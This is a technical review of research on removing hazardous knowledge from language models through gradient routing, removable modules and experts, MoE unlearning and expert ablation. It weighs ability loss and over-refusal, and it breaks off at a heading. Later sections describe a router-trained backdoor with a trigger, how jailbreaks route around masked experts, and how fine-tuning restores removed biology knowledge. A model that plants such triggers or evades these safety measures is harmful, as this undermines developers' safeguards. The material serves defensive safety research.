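Here L is the loss on example z, v is one point in the network's computation, and the sum runs over the points u that use v's output. Training is ordinary when every α is 1, and setting one to 0 stops the example from affecting weight updates through that connection.

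Suppose a sentence about viruses produces a gradient of −0.3 for an original weight of 0.50 and −0.4 for a newly added weight of 0.10. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training would move them to 0.53 and 0.14. If the mask blocks the update to the original weight, that weight stays at 0.50 while the added weight still moves to 0.14. Deleting the added weight then removes the sentence's entire effect on the two weights.

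Cloud and colleagues turned this into a three-step removal method called Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained from scratch on children's stories, and tried to remove what it learned from the stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the data. They first added neurons to certain layers. During training, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers on selected tokens from the forest stories, sometimes below zero. Finally, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

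A developer who can label hazardous text could leave it out of the training data, an approach called data filtering. The argument for routing is that it can work better when the labels are incomplete. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one entry of the vector that passes between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed, an effect they call absorption. This is plausibly because once a module has specialised in a subject, related text produces its largest updates there, whether or not it is labelled. Under filtering, an unlabelled virology paper stays in the training data and updates parameters throughout the network. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, Expand, Route, Ablate outperformed every other method in the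 comparison, including filtering.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the technique. The original masks acted on the outputs of neurons, which disturbed the gradients of other weights and still let hazardous text update some weights outside the module. Selective gradient masking instead calculates all the gradients normally for hazardous text, then sets those outside the module to zero. For text known to be harmless, it switches the module off during the forward pass, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label updates all the weights.

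The team first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. The module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. The team withheld the labels from some of the Spanish text to imitate labelling errors. With 20% unlabelled, the model read 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After the team deleted the module, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage decreased as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

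Performance on English dropped somewhat. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model predicted English about as well as a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

A second experiment tested selective gradient masking on data with real labelling errors. The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier marked 3.7% of the text as biology, but articles about medicine or the environment may contain biology too. The team compared the method with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. For any given loss on general subjects, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the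 strict filter. The loss on general subjects rose by about as much as it would with 5% less training.

The relearning test consisted of fine-tuning each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. One of the models had undergone representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which corrupts a trained model's internal vectors on the unwanted subject.

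| How the team removed biology | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

After deletion, the model took as long to relearn biology as a model that had never read the biology articles took to learn it, which is about the best result any removal method could achieve. Relearning took 92 million tokens, roughly two thirds of the biology in the original training data. Someone with a good collection of biology texts could still restore the knowledge, but would have to repeat most of the biology training.

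Shilov and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept. The models are tiny and dense, and the experiments use ordinary biology as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. Models this small don't give meaningful results on WMDP, so the evidence consists of loss measurements.

### Several modules in one larger model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to 5 billion parameters. They placed four small modules beside the main feed-forward network in each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The modules resemble experts, but an operator, rather than a router, chooses which ones to switch on. One training run therefore yields 16 possible combinations, whereas data filtering would need a separate run for each.

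Their routing is less strict than selective gradient masking. In the main experiments, which used 800-million-parameter models, every batch of virology text updated the virology module, and half the time it also updated the shared parameters.

Results are reported as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss as the model being tested. A ratio of 0.60 on virology means the tested model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The table shows results for a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the removable subjects. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

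| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A ratio of 0.77 is consistent with removal, because a model trained without the topic reached 0.78. Stories on other topics teach most of the same language. MaxEnt's effect almost vanished after fine-tuning.

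In the 800-million-parameter models, the modules outperformed both alternatives when labels were missing. With only half the data labelled, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. It was also 0.85 with the simpler method of training a model on general data and then adding a low-rank adapter for each subject. With complete labels, the adapters performed about as well as the modules, so a developer with very good labels has less reason to adopt the more complicated method. Unlike the modules, though, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once.

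Performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as models grew, with both modules and filtering. That is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. Their relearning test in the larger models used about half a million tokens per subject, so it simulated only a weak attacker. They also did not study how instruction tuning or safety training would affect the separation, and a model needs both before it can be deployed as a chatbot.

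### Experts trained on separate data

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI built FlexOlmo, an MoE model with removable experts. They wanted organisations to be able to contribute to it without handing over their data, and to withdraw later.

The starting point was a dense model of 7 billion parameters trained on public web text. For each private dataset, the researchers made a two-expert model from copies of the dense model's feed-forward networks. One expert and the attention layers stayed frozen while the other expert trained on 50 billion tokens of private data. Because every new expert learned to work alongside the same frozen one, the experts could later work together without joint training. Each expert had its own row of the router, which started as an average of numerical summaries of documents from its dataset. Stacking the rows produced the full router.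 The final model has eight experts, of which four run per token, and 37 billion parameters in total.

An operator can drop a dataset by removing its expert and the matching router row. In one experiment, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but barely changed its performance on unrelated tasks.

This is the cleanest removal of a whole expert in the literature discussed so far, but the expert could have added little to the model's news writing. The public model, which had no news dataset, already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Maths would be a harder test, because the maths score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 when the team added the private experts. The guarantee also covers only the removed expert's dataset. If the public web text includes virology, deleting a virology expert leaves whatever the public expert learned about the subject.

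Keeping the data separate did not reduce performance much. Shi and colleagues found that a smaller version with four experts scored 47.8 on average, compared with 46.3 for an ordinary MoE model trained on the combined data with the same computing budget. With twice the budget, the ordinary model scored 51.5.

### Unlearning in a finished MoE model

Most developers who worry about hazardous knowledge already have a trained model. Machine unlearning tries to remove the knowledge by training the model further, usually with one term in the loss that damages performance on the unwanted text and another that protects performance on ordinary text. RMU's version is

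$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harm}}\,\lVert \phi(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\,\lVert \phi(t) - \phi_0(t) \rVert^2$$

where φ(t) is the model's internal vector for token t, φ₀(t) is the same vector before unlearning, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α set the strength of each term.

Researchers designed these methods for dense models, which have no router. In an MoE model, unlearning can also change the routing, so that ordinary text passes through a combination of experts that the model did not learn to use for it. *GRIP* (2026) describes how updates to the router change which experts it selects. It measures the overlap on ordinary text by dividing the number of experts chosen both before and after unlearning by the total number chosen at either time. If a token keeps six of its eight experts and gains two new ones, the overlap is 6/10, or 0.6. On hazardous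 text, the router could learn to avoid the expert that holds the hazardous knowledge. The test score would then fall, and unlearning would appear to have worked, even though the knowledge was still in the model.

The protective term can also fail to reach the experts that need it. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that unwanted text often activates a few experts heavily, while ordinary text may activate them much less. An expert that runs on 20% of the unwanted tokens but 4% of the ordinary ones gets a strong signal to forget and a weak one to preserve its other functions.

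To limit such damage, an earlier method, *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), confined unlearning to the expert most active on the unwanted knowledge and anchored the router so that it kept selecting that expert. In tests on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this worked better than picking an expert at random. Xie and colleagues instead give more weight to the ordinary tokens that reach the heavily used experts. *GRIP* constrains the router and works with different unlearning algorithms. All three make unlearning more precise, but the affected experts stay in the model and keep whatever the unlearning failed to erase.

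### Moving knowledge into new experts

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the strong claim its best test so far. Their method, REX, adds removable experts to a finished MoE model and is meant to move hazardous knowledge into them. They applied it to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which are far larger than the models in the masking experiments.

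In each layer, they found the eight experts whose activity was most skewed towards hazardous text, using a difference in activation rates much like SteerMoE's. They copied these experts to make the removable ones and reduced the originals to between 30% and 70% of their strength. During the training that followed, hazardous text updated only the new experts, and ordinary text updated only the original ones, with the new experts masked. Two extra loss terms trained the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and ordinary tokens elsewhere. They then deleted the new experts and used a light round of RMU on the hazardous knowledge that remained.

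The table shows accuracy on the biology part of WMDP. The last three rows show accuracy after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which the team had removed the life-science material.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
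| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| New experts deleted, RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deletion alone left much of the knowledge in place. Qwen3.5 kept about 65% of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, and Gemma 4 kept about 84%. Gradient masking without the rest of the method did worse on Intern-S2, leaving accuracy at 68.4%. Masking stops new knowledge from entering the original experts but does not remove knowledge already there from pretraining. This is good evidence for the strong claim, since even a model given several hundred million tokens of extra training for the purpose did not separate cleanly.

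The effect on accuracy depended on which experts were deleted. Deleting the new experts from Intern-S2 lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random left it almost unchanged, at an average of 78.9% over five trials. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, was about equal in both cases.

After fine-tuning, models treated with REX also had less hazardous knowledge than those treated with any ordinary unlearning method that had left the model usable, in all six combinations of model and subject. But the figures in the last row of the table, such as 42.8% for Qwen3.5, apply to a developer who fine-tunes the complete model and deletes the hazardous experts just before release. The row above is closer to the situation of a member of the public who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it. In that row, Qwen3.5's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 63.0%.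 The fine-tuning instructions contained no life-science material, so someone who fine-tuned on biology texts would presumably recover more.

### Cost, labels and dual-use knowledge

Selective gradient masking and the modules of Roland and colleagues both require pretraining from scratch, so neither can be applied to an existing model. For a model that a developer is going to train anyway, the extra computation is modest. Shilov and colleagues put it at 5% to 6%. Roland and colleagues matched the ordinary training budget, but they acknowledge that building the method into a production system would take significant effort. REX needs much less computation, using at most 273 million tokens to move the knowledge, but it leaves the residue shown in the table above because it starts after pretraining.

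The developer must also name the hazards in advance. Absorption helps with documents that the labels miss, but there will be no module for a danger that nobody anticipated. Labels can also be too broad. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents with a precision of only 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Deleting the module would remove much of what it learned from those harmless documents. Letting uncertain text train the whole network reduces this loss but risks more leakage.

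The hardest objection to answer is that some knowledge has both harmful and harmless uses, which better labels cannot separate. The ten biology and health subjects in MMLU make up 15% of its questions, but Jin and colleagues found that they accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline in accuracy after hazardous biology was removed. In Intern-S2, accuracy on these subjects was 68.2% after deletion and cleanup, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone, while the gap on all other subjects was one point. The developer can keep the full model for vetted researchers, which is an advantage over filtering, but every other user, including medical students, gets the weaker one.

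Removing knowledge also does nothing about harms that require no specialist knowledge, such as harassment and many kinds of fraud. An attacker can supply missing information in the prompt, and a model with no disposition to refuse may help to apply it. None of these studies tested whether a removable module could hold a language model's willingness to answer harmful requests. The nearest evidence is a toy experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who trained an agent to move to two kinds of square on a grid and used gradient routing to give each behaviour its own module. Deleting one module steered the agent towards the other kind of square, even when only 1% of the training data had labels. Training can therefore place a behaviour in a removable module in a very simple system, but this is untested for refusal in a large MoE model.

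## What switching off experts costs in general ability

The number of experts a developer switches off for safety is a poor guide to how much general ability the model loses. Deleting three experts can ruin a model that has more than six thousand, yet engineers have deleted half of the same model's experts and its scores on programming tests fell by less than two points. Most of the evidence comes from research on expert pruning, which measures what a model can still do after losing experts.

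### Three experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B cannot lose

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, recorded the largest output value each expert produced. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts reached 744, 540 and 430, and the next highest reached only 63.5. Layers 1, 2 and 3 each contain one of the three. The team calls such experts "super experts" and found one in Mixtral, two in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and ten among the 15,677 experts of DeepSeek-R1.

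To test how important these experts are, the team skipped them whenever the router chose them, which is the zeroing described earlier. As a control, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-30B-A3B answered correctly. In the last four rows, the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Test | Original | 3 super experts removed | 3 random experts removed |
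|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.8 | 56.0 | 77.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.6 | 42.4 | 89.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 61.6 | 18.7 | 61.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 88.0 | 1.4 | 89.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 80.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 43.9 | 0.0 | 42.7 |

Removing random experts made almost no difference, even when they came from the same layers as the super experts. Without the super experts, the model repeated itself on nearly every MATH-500 problem until it reached the length limit. On GPQA, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it often failed to give an answer.

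The damage spreads through attention. A language model directs a large share of its attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is, and this "attention sink" keeps the rest of the attention pattern stable. The router sends the first token to the super experts with unusually high scores, and their extreme outputs mark that token for all later layers. Removing the super experts reduced the attention going to the first token by about 90% in most layers.

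An expert's output size and layer both matter. Some experts in the final layers also produce extreme values, but those values don't feed the attention sink, and Su and colleagues don't consider these experts important.

A safety developer can avoid switching off super experts by mistake. The team found the same ones with every kind of text it used, and published a tool that finds them. The base and finished versions of each model also had the same super experts, so safety training had not changed which experts they were. A score like SteerMoE's should seldom select one, because super experts act on the first token, which every text has whether the model refuses or complies.

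### What makes an expert expendable

The simplest way to choose which experts to delete is to pick those that run least often, but this can sharply reduce a model's performance. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) deleted half of the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large programming model. Choosing by frequency lowered its average score on two coding tests from 63.6% to 1.0%, while choosing by their own criterion, REAP, lowered it to 61.9%.

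Their argument starts from what happens to one token. Suppose the router would have picked expert j, but j is gone and expert i runs instead. If g is the weight on an expert's output f, the main error in the layer's output is

$$g_j f_j - g'_i f_i$$

The error is small if the missing expert had a low weight or a small output. It is also small if the substitute computes nearly the same thing, because the two terms then almost cancel. The expression doesn't include how often expert j runs. That frequency determines how many tokens are affected, but a rare error can still be serious for the task in which it occurs.

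REAP therefore scores each expert by its average contribution over only those tokens on which it runs:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x) \rVert$$

X_j is the set of tokens that reach expert j, and the double bars denote the size of the expert's output. Suppose expert A runs on 10,000 tokens, each time with weight 0.05 and an output of size 4, which gives it a score of 0.2. Expert B runs on only 200 tokens, but with weight 0.3 and an output of size 10, which gives it a score of 3. REAP would delete A because its score is lower, while pruning by frequency would delete B, which may specialize in some unusual task.

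The score rates each expert separately, so it doesn't account for redundancy. If two experts do similar work, it may be safe to delete either one but not both. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) records, for every pair of experts in a layer, how strongly both contribute when the router picks them for the same token. Redundancy is probably common. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, argue that training produces it, because the pressure to spread work evenly across experts sometimes sends tokens to less suitable ones.

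SteerMoE and SAFEx, by contrast, rank experts by activity alone and ignore the size of their output. Such a ranking may identify experts linked to refusal, but it doesn't show which other abilities the model will lose when those experts are switched off.

### How much engineers can delete

Lasby and colleagues deleted 25% or 50% of the experts in every layer without further training. The table gives their REAP results as percentages. The maths score averages GSM8K and MATH-500. For creative writing, GPT-4o graded the replies to 146 prompts. The last column averages eight multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU.

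| Model | Experts deleted | Code | Maths | Creative writing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | none | 55.8 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 72.1 |
| | 25% | 55.1 | 88.8 | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| | 50% | 54.1 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | none | 58.0 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| | 25% | 58.5 | 87.9 | 83.1 | 67.4 |
| | 50% | 51.5 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 55.4 |

Removing a quarter of the experts barely affected code, maths or writing. Removing half lowered creative writing scores by 8 to 9 points and the multiple-choice average by about 20. On MMLU, Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 77.9% to 49.6%. This may be because a model needs a fairly narrow set of skills to write programs, while facts about law, medicine and history are spread across many experts.

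However, the scores in each row come from more than one pruned model. The team chose which experts to delete using programming examples for the code and multiple-choice columns, maths problems for the maths column and stories for the writing column. An operator who needs one model for everything should expect to lose more. When the team used a mixture of the three kinds of text, accuracy was lower than with matched text, though REAP held up better than the other methods.

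The largest models lost less ability when experts were removed. Removing a quarter of Qwen3-Coder-480B's experts lowered its multiple-choice score by 0.2 points and did not lower its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. Mixtral has only eight large experts per layer, and removing four of them cut its coding score from 29.6% to 16.5%.

Salim and colleagues removed experts from GPT-OSS-20B and tested it on maths and general knowledge. They chose which experts to keep by how closely the pruned layer reproduced the original layer's output. The model matched its original scores with about half of its experts removed and scored highest with about a quarter removed. In one comparison, MMLU accuracy rose from 56.3% to 61.7% after pruning. Pruning is unlikely to have made the model more knowledgeable, and the gain may have more to do with how the model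 handles that test's format.

These results seem to conflict with those of Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, who abandoned static pruning because masking a quarter of the experts did too much damage. The rule for selecting experts and the text used to apply it may explain the difference.

### The choice of text decides which skills survive

Engineers score experts by running a sample of text, called the calibration set, through the model. An expert that matters only for programming will seem unused if the sample consists of news stories. Lasby and colleagues pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B twice, once using programming instructions as the sample and once using ordinary web pages, and deleted 25% of the experts each time. Before pruning, the model scored 55.8% on code and 72.1% on multiple choice.

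| Selection rule | Code, programming sample | Code, web sample | Multiple choice, programming sample | Multiple choice, web sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the expert runs | 55.3 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 70.9 |
| Total size of its outputs | 55.4 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| REAP | 55.1 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 70.2 |

Under the first two rules, the web sample produced a model that lost about one point on multiple choice but solved no programming problems. Many of the models pruned this way could not produce coherent output on the coding tests. A developer who checked only the multiple-choice average would have thought the model was almost undamaged. REAP did much better here, but on ERNIE-4.5-21B its coding score still fell from 52.3% to 13.3% with the web sample, while multiple choice fell by less than three points.

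In the usual multiple-choice test, the evaluator supplies each possible answer and checks which one the model gives the highest probability. The model doesn't generate any text, so it can pass even if its own writing would become incoherent after a sentence or two.

Perplexity, the other traditional measure, misses the same kind of damage. When Su and colleagues removed the ten super experts from DeepSeek-R1, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, but its MATH-500 score fell from 97.6% to 4.0%.

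MMLU scores have been just as misleading in safety work. Jin and colleagues tested CEU, an unlearning method that does not remove experts, on Qwen3.5. The model's MMLU score fell only from 82.4% to 81.0%, while its GSM8K score fell from 85.8% to 3.8%.

Calibration mattered less in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), which kept eight experts per layer and varied the subject of the calibration text. This changed between 22% and 30% of the chosen experts, but final accuracy moved by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. That accuracy is an average of five multiple-choice tests, so it could have missed a loss like the one in coding. The method also trains the smaller model to imitate the original, which may repair some of the damage.

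The amount of text used to choose which experts to delete may matter too. In *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026), using a small sample of 20 texts per subject changed 42 of the 192 experts marked for deletion. Small samples tended to preserve general knowledge, while large ones gave more even performance across subjects. Salim and colleagues, however, found little benefit from larger samples.

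The harmful and harmless prompts that a developer uses to rank experts serve as the calibration set for a safety ablation. These are mostly short requests in English. An expert needed for database queries or Swahili may hardly run on them, so the ranking would not protect it from being switched off. Orgad and colleagues spared weights that mattered for benign tasks, and a developer who switches off whole experts could do the same with little extra work, using a REAP score computed on a broad mixture of text.

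### Deactivating experts while a model reasons

Pruning studies delete experts that seem to do little, whereas a safety developer switches off experts because they are linked to some behaviour. The closest test of the latter on ordinary tasks is in *Routes of Reasoning*, where Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) used SteerMoE's promotion and demotion of experts to try to stop reasoning models from checking answers they had already found. They applied it to Gemma 4, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B.

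GPT-5.5 labelled each sentence of the models' reasoning as planning, execution (working out a new result), restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. The researchers then looked for experts that run more often during one kind of sentence than overall. For each model and test, they tried several sets of experts on separate development problems and kept the best set.

The tests covered competition maths at two levels, hard science questions and cryptography, giving 16 combinations of model and test. The selected interventions shortened the models' output in all 16, by a median of 30.4%. Accuracy was unchanged or higher in 14 and fell by at most half a percentage point in the other two. Every selected set of interventions reduced the influence of planning experts.

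This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone, but it is a best case because the experts were carefully selected. When the researchers changed equally large random sets of experts, the output became longer in 14 of the 16 combinations and accuracy often fell. Removing three random experts was harmless in the work on super experts, but some of the random sets here contained 200.

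The result also depended heavily on which behaviour the experts supported. On 100 maths problems, turning down 200 planning experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B shortened the output by 22%. Turning down execution experts lengthened it by 52%, and a stronger version of the same change reduced accuracy to 40%.

In one problem, the model had to count the ways to choose 4 soldiers from 5 and 8 from 10. With 30 execution experts turned down, it still got the right answer, 225, but it multiplied out factorials in full and took 64 sentences instead of 31. With 100 turned down, it repeated the same piece of arithmetic until it reached the 16,384-token limit. Marking only final answers would have missed the decline with 30 experts turned down, so output length is a useful early warning.

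Suppressing planning does little harm because most planning comes after the model's first answer. Qwen3.6 typically reached its first answer 8% of the way through its reasoning, and more than four fifths of its planning sentences came later. When Wang and colleagues turned planning experts down only before the first answer, the model needed 422 tokens to reach that answer, compared with 441 normally. A safety ablation can't wait until after the first answer, because it has to act before the model decides whether to refuse.

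The researchers did not check GPT-5.5's labels against human ones, and they did not test creative writing, conversation or long tasks with tools. They also found that promoting experts linked to a behaviour did not reliably improve accuracy.

### What the safety studies measured

The table lists the checks for side effects in five of the studies that tried to make a model safer or keep it safe. One of them, *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), retrains the experts it identifies as critical for safety. It reports that this leads to less over-refusal than ordinary safety training of the whole model and preserves general performance. It is one of the few studies to treat over-refusal as a main result.

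| Study | Ability tests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| SteerMoE (safety runs) | fluency only | 100 suspicious-sounding prompts |
| *MASCing* | MMLU, GSM8K, following instructions | general reasoning questions |
| Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues | MMLU, GSM8K | XSTest |
| SEAL | five tests, including maths, knowledge and truthfulness | none in the main results |
| *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* | MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA | over-refusal |

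GSM8K is the most useful of these ability tests because the model has to write out a solution. But its problems take only a few steps. Without its super experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B still solved 42.4% of them, even though it could no longer solve any AIME problems. None of the tests in the table requires thousands of tokens of reasoning, so they could easily have missed a moderate loss in the ability to reason at that length.

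Tool use is also missing, and it can decline even when other skills don't. Lasby and colleagues pruned Kimi-K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, and tested whether it could call software functions correctly over several turns of conversation. Its score fell from 35.5% to 26.3% with a quarter of the experts deleted and to 16.4% with half deleted. Its coding score hardly changed, moving from 63.1% to 64.0% and then 62.4%. Qwen3-Coder-480B showed no such decline in tool use, so the loss is hard to predict from one model to the next.

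Almost nothing is known about how switching off experts affects performance in rare languages. Salim and colleagues used English text to choose which experts to prune, then tested GPT-OSS-20B in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. Performance held up in all seven languages under moderate pruning. Under heavier pruning, it fell faster when the text used to choose experts was in a different language from the test. These languages are among the best represented on the internet, and the test was multiple choice. Performance in Yoruba or Khmer might be much worse, since the experts used for those languages would be the first to look idle in an English sample.

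For a safety measure, the most important gap in testing is harmless questions close to hazardous subjects, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. XSTest covers some of these questions, but few tests measure whether the answers are still correct and complete. The MMLU average hides such losses, as it did in Jin and colleagues' experiments, so developers should report scores for biology and health subjects separately.

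### Harmful answers avoided and harmless requests refused

Even a small rise in over-refusal can outweigh a large gain in safety if harmful requests are rare.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which one in a thousand is harmful. Switching off some experts lowers the harmful compliance rate by 30 percentage points and raises over-refusal by 3. These effects are close to the averages in *MASCing*, but the share of harmful requests is a guess. The change then prevents 300 harmful answers out of 1,000 harmful requests. It also causes 29,970 wrongful refusals out of 999,000 harmless ones, or about 100 for every harmful answer avoided. In general the ratio is

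$$\frac{\text{wrongful refusals}}{\text{harmful answers avoided}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\Delta R}{p\,\Delta H}$$

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, ΔR is the rise in over-refusal and ΔH is the fall in harmful compliance. The change is worthwhile only if one harmful answer does more damage than that many wrongful refusals. For help with a biological weapon, a hundred refusals would be a trivial price. For a rude limerick, it would be absurd.

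The ratio is very sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows. In the second row, harmful requests are ten times as common. In the third, the extra refusals affect only the 1% of harmless requests that sound suspicious. In the fourth, harmful compliance starts at only 1.3%, the rate Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured for Qwen3-30B-A3B on plain requests, and falls to zero after the ablation.

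| Assumption | Harmful answers avoided | Extra wrongful refusals | Refusals per harmful answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 300 | 29,970 | 100 |
| 1 request in 100 is harmful | 3,000 | 29,700 | 10 |
| Only suspicious-sounding requests affected | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance falls from 1.3% to zero | 13 | 29,970 | 2,305 |

A developer therefore needs to know which harmless requests an over-refusal figure was measured on. Three points of over-refusal may mean a few hundred refusals in real use if measured on XSTest, but thirty thousand if measured on ordinary reasoning questions. The last row suggests that a model that already refuses nearly all plain requests has little to gain from an ablation unless many of its users attempt jailbreaks.

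Lost ability can affect more harmless requests than over-refusal does. If the same ablation also lowered accuracy by 4 points, and everyday requests were about as hard as the test questions, up to 39,960 harmless requests would get a worse answer. Some of these would be requests that the model wrongly refuses.

A developer can turn masking on for some requests and not others, which is impossible with permanent deletion, and this can reduce both wrongful refusals and worse answers. Suppose a separate filter flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and the service masks the experts only for flagged requests. The service would still avoid 270 harmful answers, with about 300 wrongful refusals and 400 worse answers.

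## Whether the safety gain lasts under jailbreaks and further training

Ablation remains as effective at preventing harmful answers after deployment as it was in the experiment only if the same experts keep the same functions. Users reword requests, write in other languages and hold long conversations, and developers keep training models after release. Any of these can change which experts run, while the list of experts to switch off stays the same.

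### Experts chosen from one set of prompts

A jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with other text, so the same words can reach the router as different vectors and go to different experts. The control experts in *SAFEx* run less often under jailbreaks than on plain harmful requests. Masking an expert that would not have run has no effect. A list compiled from plain requests will also miss any expert that contributes to harmful answers only during role-play.

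SteerMoE's expert list may work less well against multi-turn attacks because it comes from single questions and answers. With that list, Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 20 points under the AIM jailbreak but only 5.6 against the multi-turn attacks in *MASCing*. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two teams may have used different settings. The learned mask did far better on those attacks, but it had been trained on multi-turn attacks.

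Expert lists like SteerMoE's are based on averages over many tokens. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether such averages predict what an expert does for a single token. They sampled 200 positions in Wikipedia text for each of five layers per model in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At each position they ranked the active experts by an average, such as how often each one runs or how large its output is, then zeroed the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked in turn. If the average predicted an expert's effect, zeroing the top expert would worsen the model's prediction more than zeroing the bottom one. They tried four averages and found no reliable difference in any of the 60 combinations of model, layer and average. Ranking by the router's weight for that token did better, but only in OLMoE's last layer.

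This is a reason for caution about safety lists, but it doesn't refute them. The test measured prediction on ordinary text, and SteerMoE's score compares two kinds of answer instead of counting activity alone. Averages can also matter a great deal when engineers delete many experts at once. Lasby and colleagues found that the rule for choosing which experts to delete determined whether a model could still write programs.

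A safety gain measured in one language may not carry over to others. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* describes language models as mixing language-specific components with shared ones, and tests whether bad behaviour trained in English spreads to eight other languages in a small model family called Tiny Aya. A list of experts compiled in English should carry over to Swahili if the experts behind harmful answers are shared, but will not if they are language-specific. None of the masking experiments described here chose experts in one language and measured refusal in another.

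A model can behave normally on every ordinary test but differently on a few special inputs. In *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, researchers froze OLMoE's experts and trained only its router on contaminated data. Inputs containing a trigger then produced the target behaviour about 99.8% of the time, while accuracy on clean inputs held up. Masking the expert most associated with the trigger in each layer reduced the effect. Masking can therefore work well when the behaviour depends on routing, but a developer who tested only clean inputs would not have known it was needed.

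### What a held-out test would need

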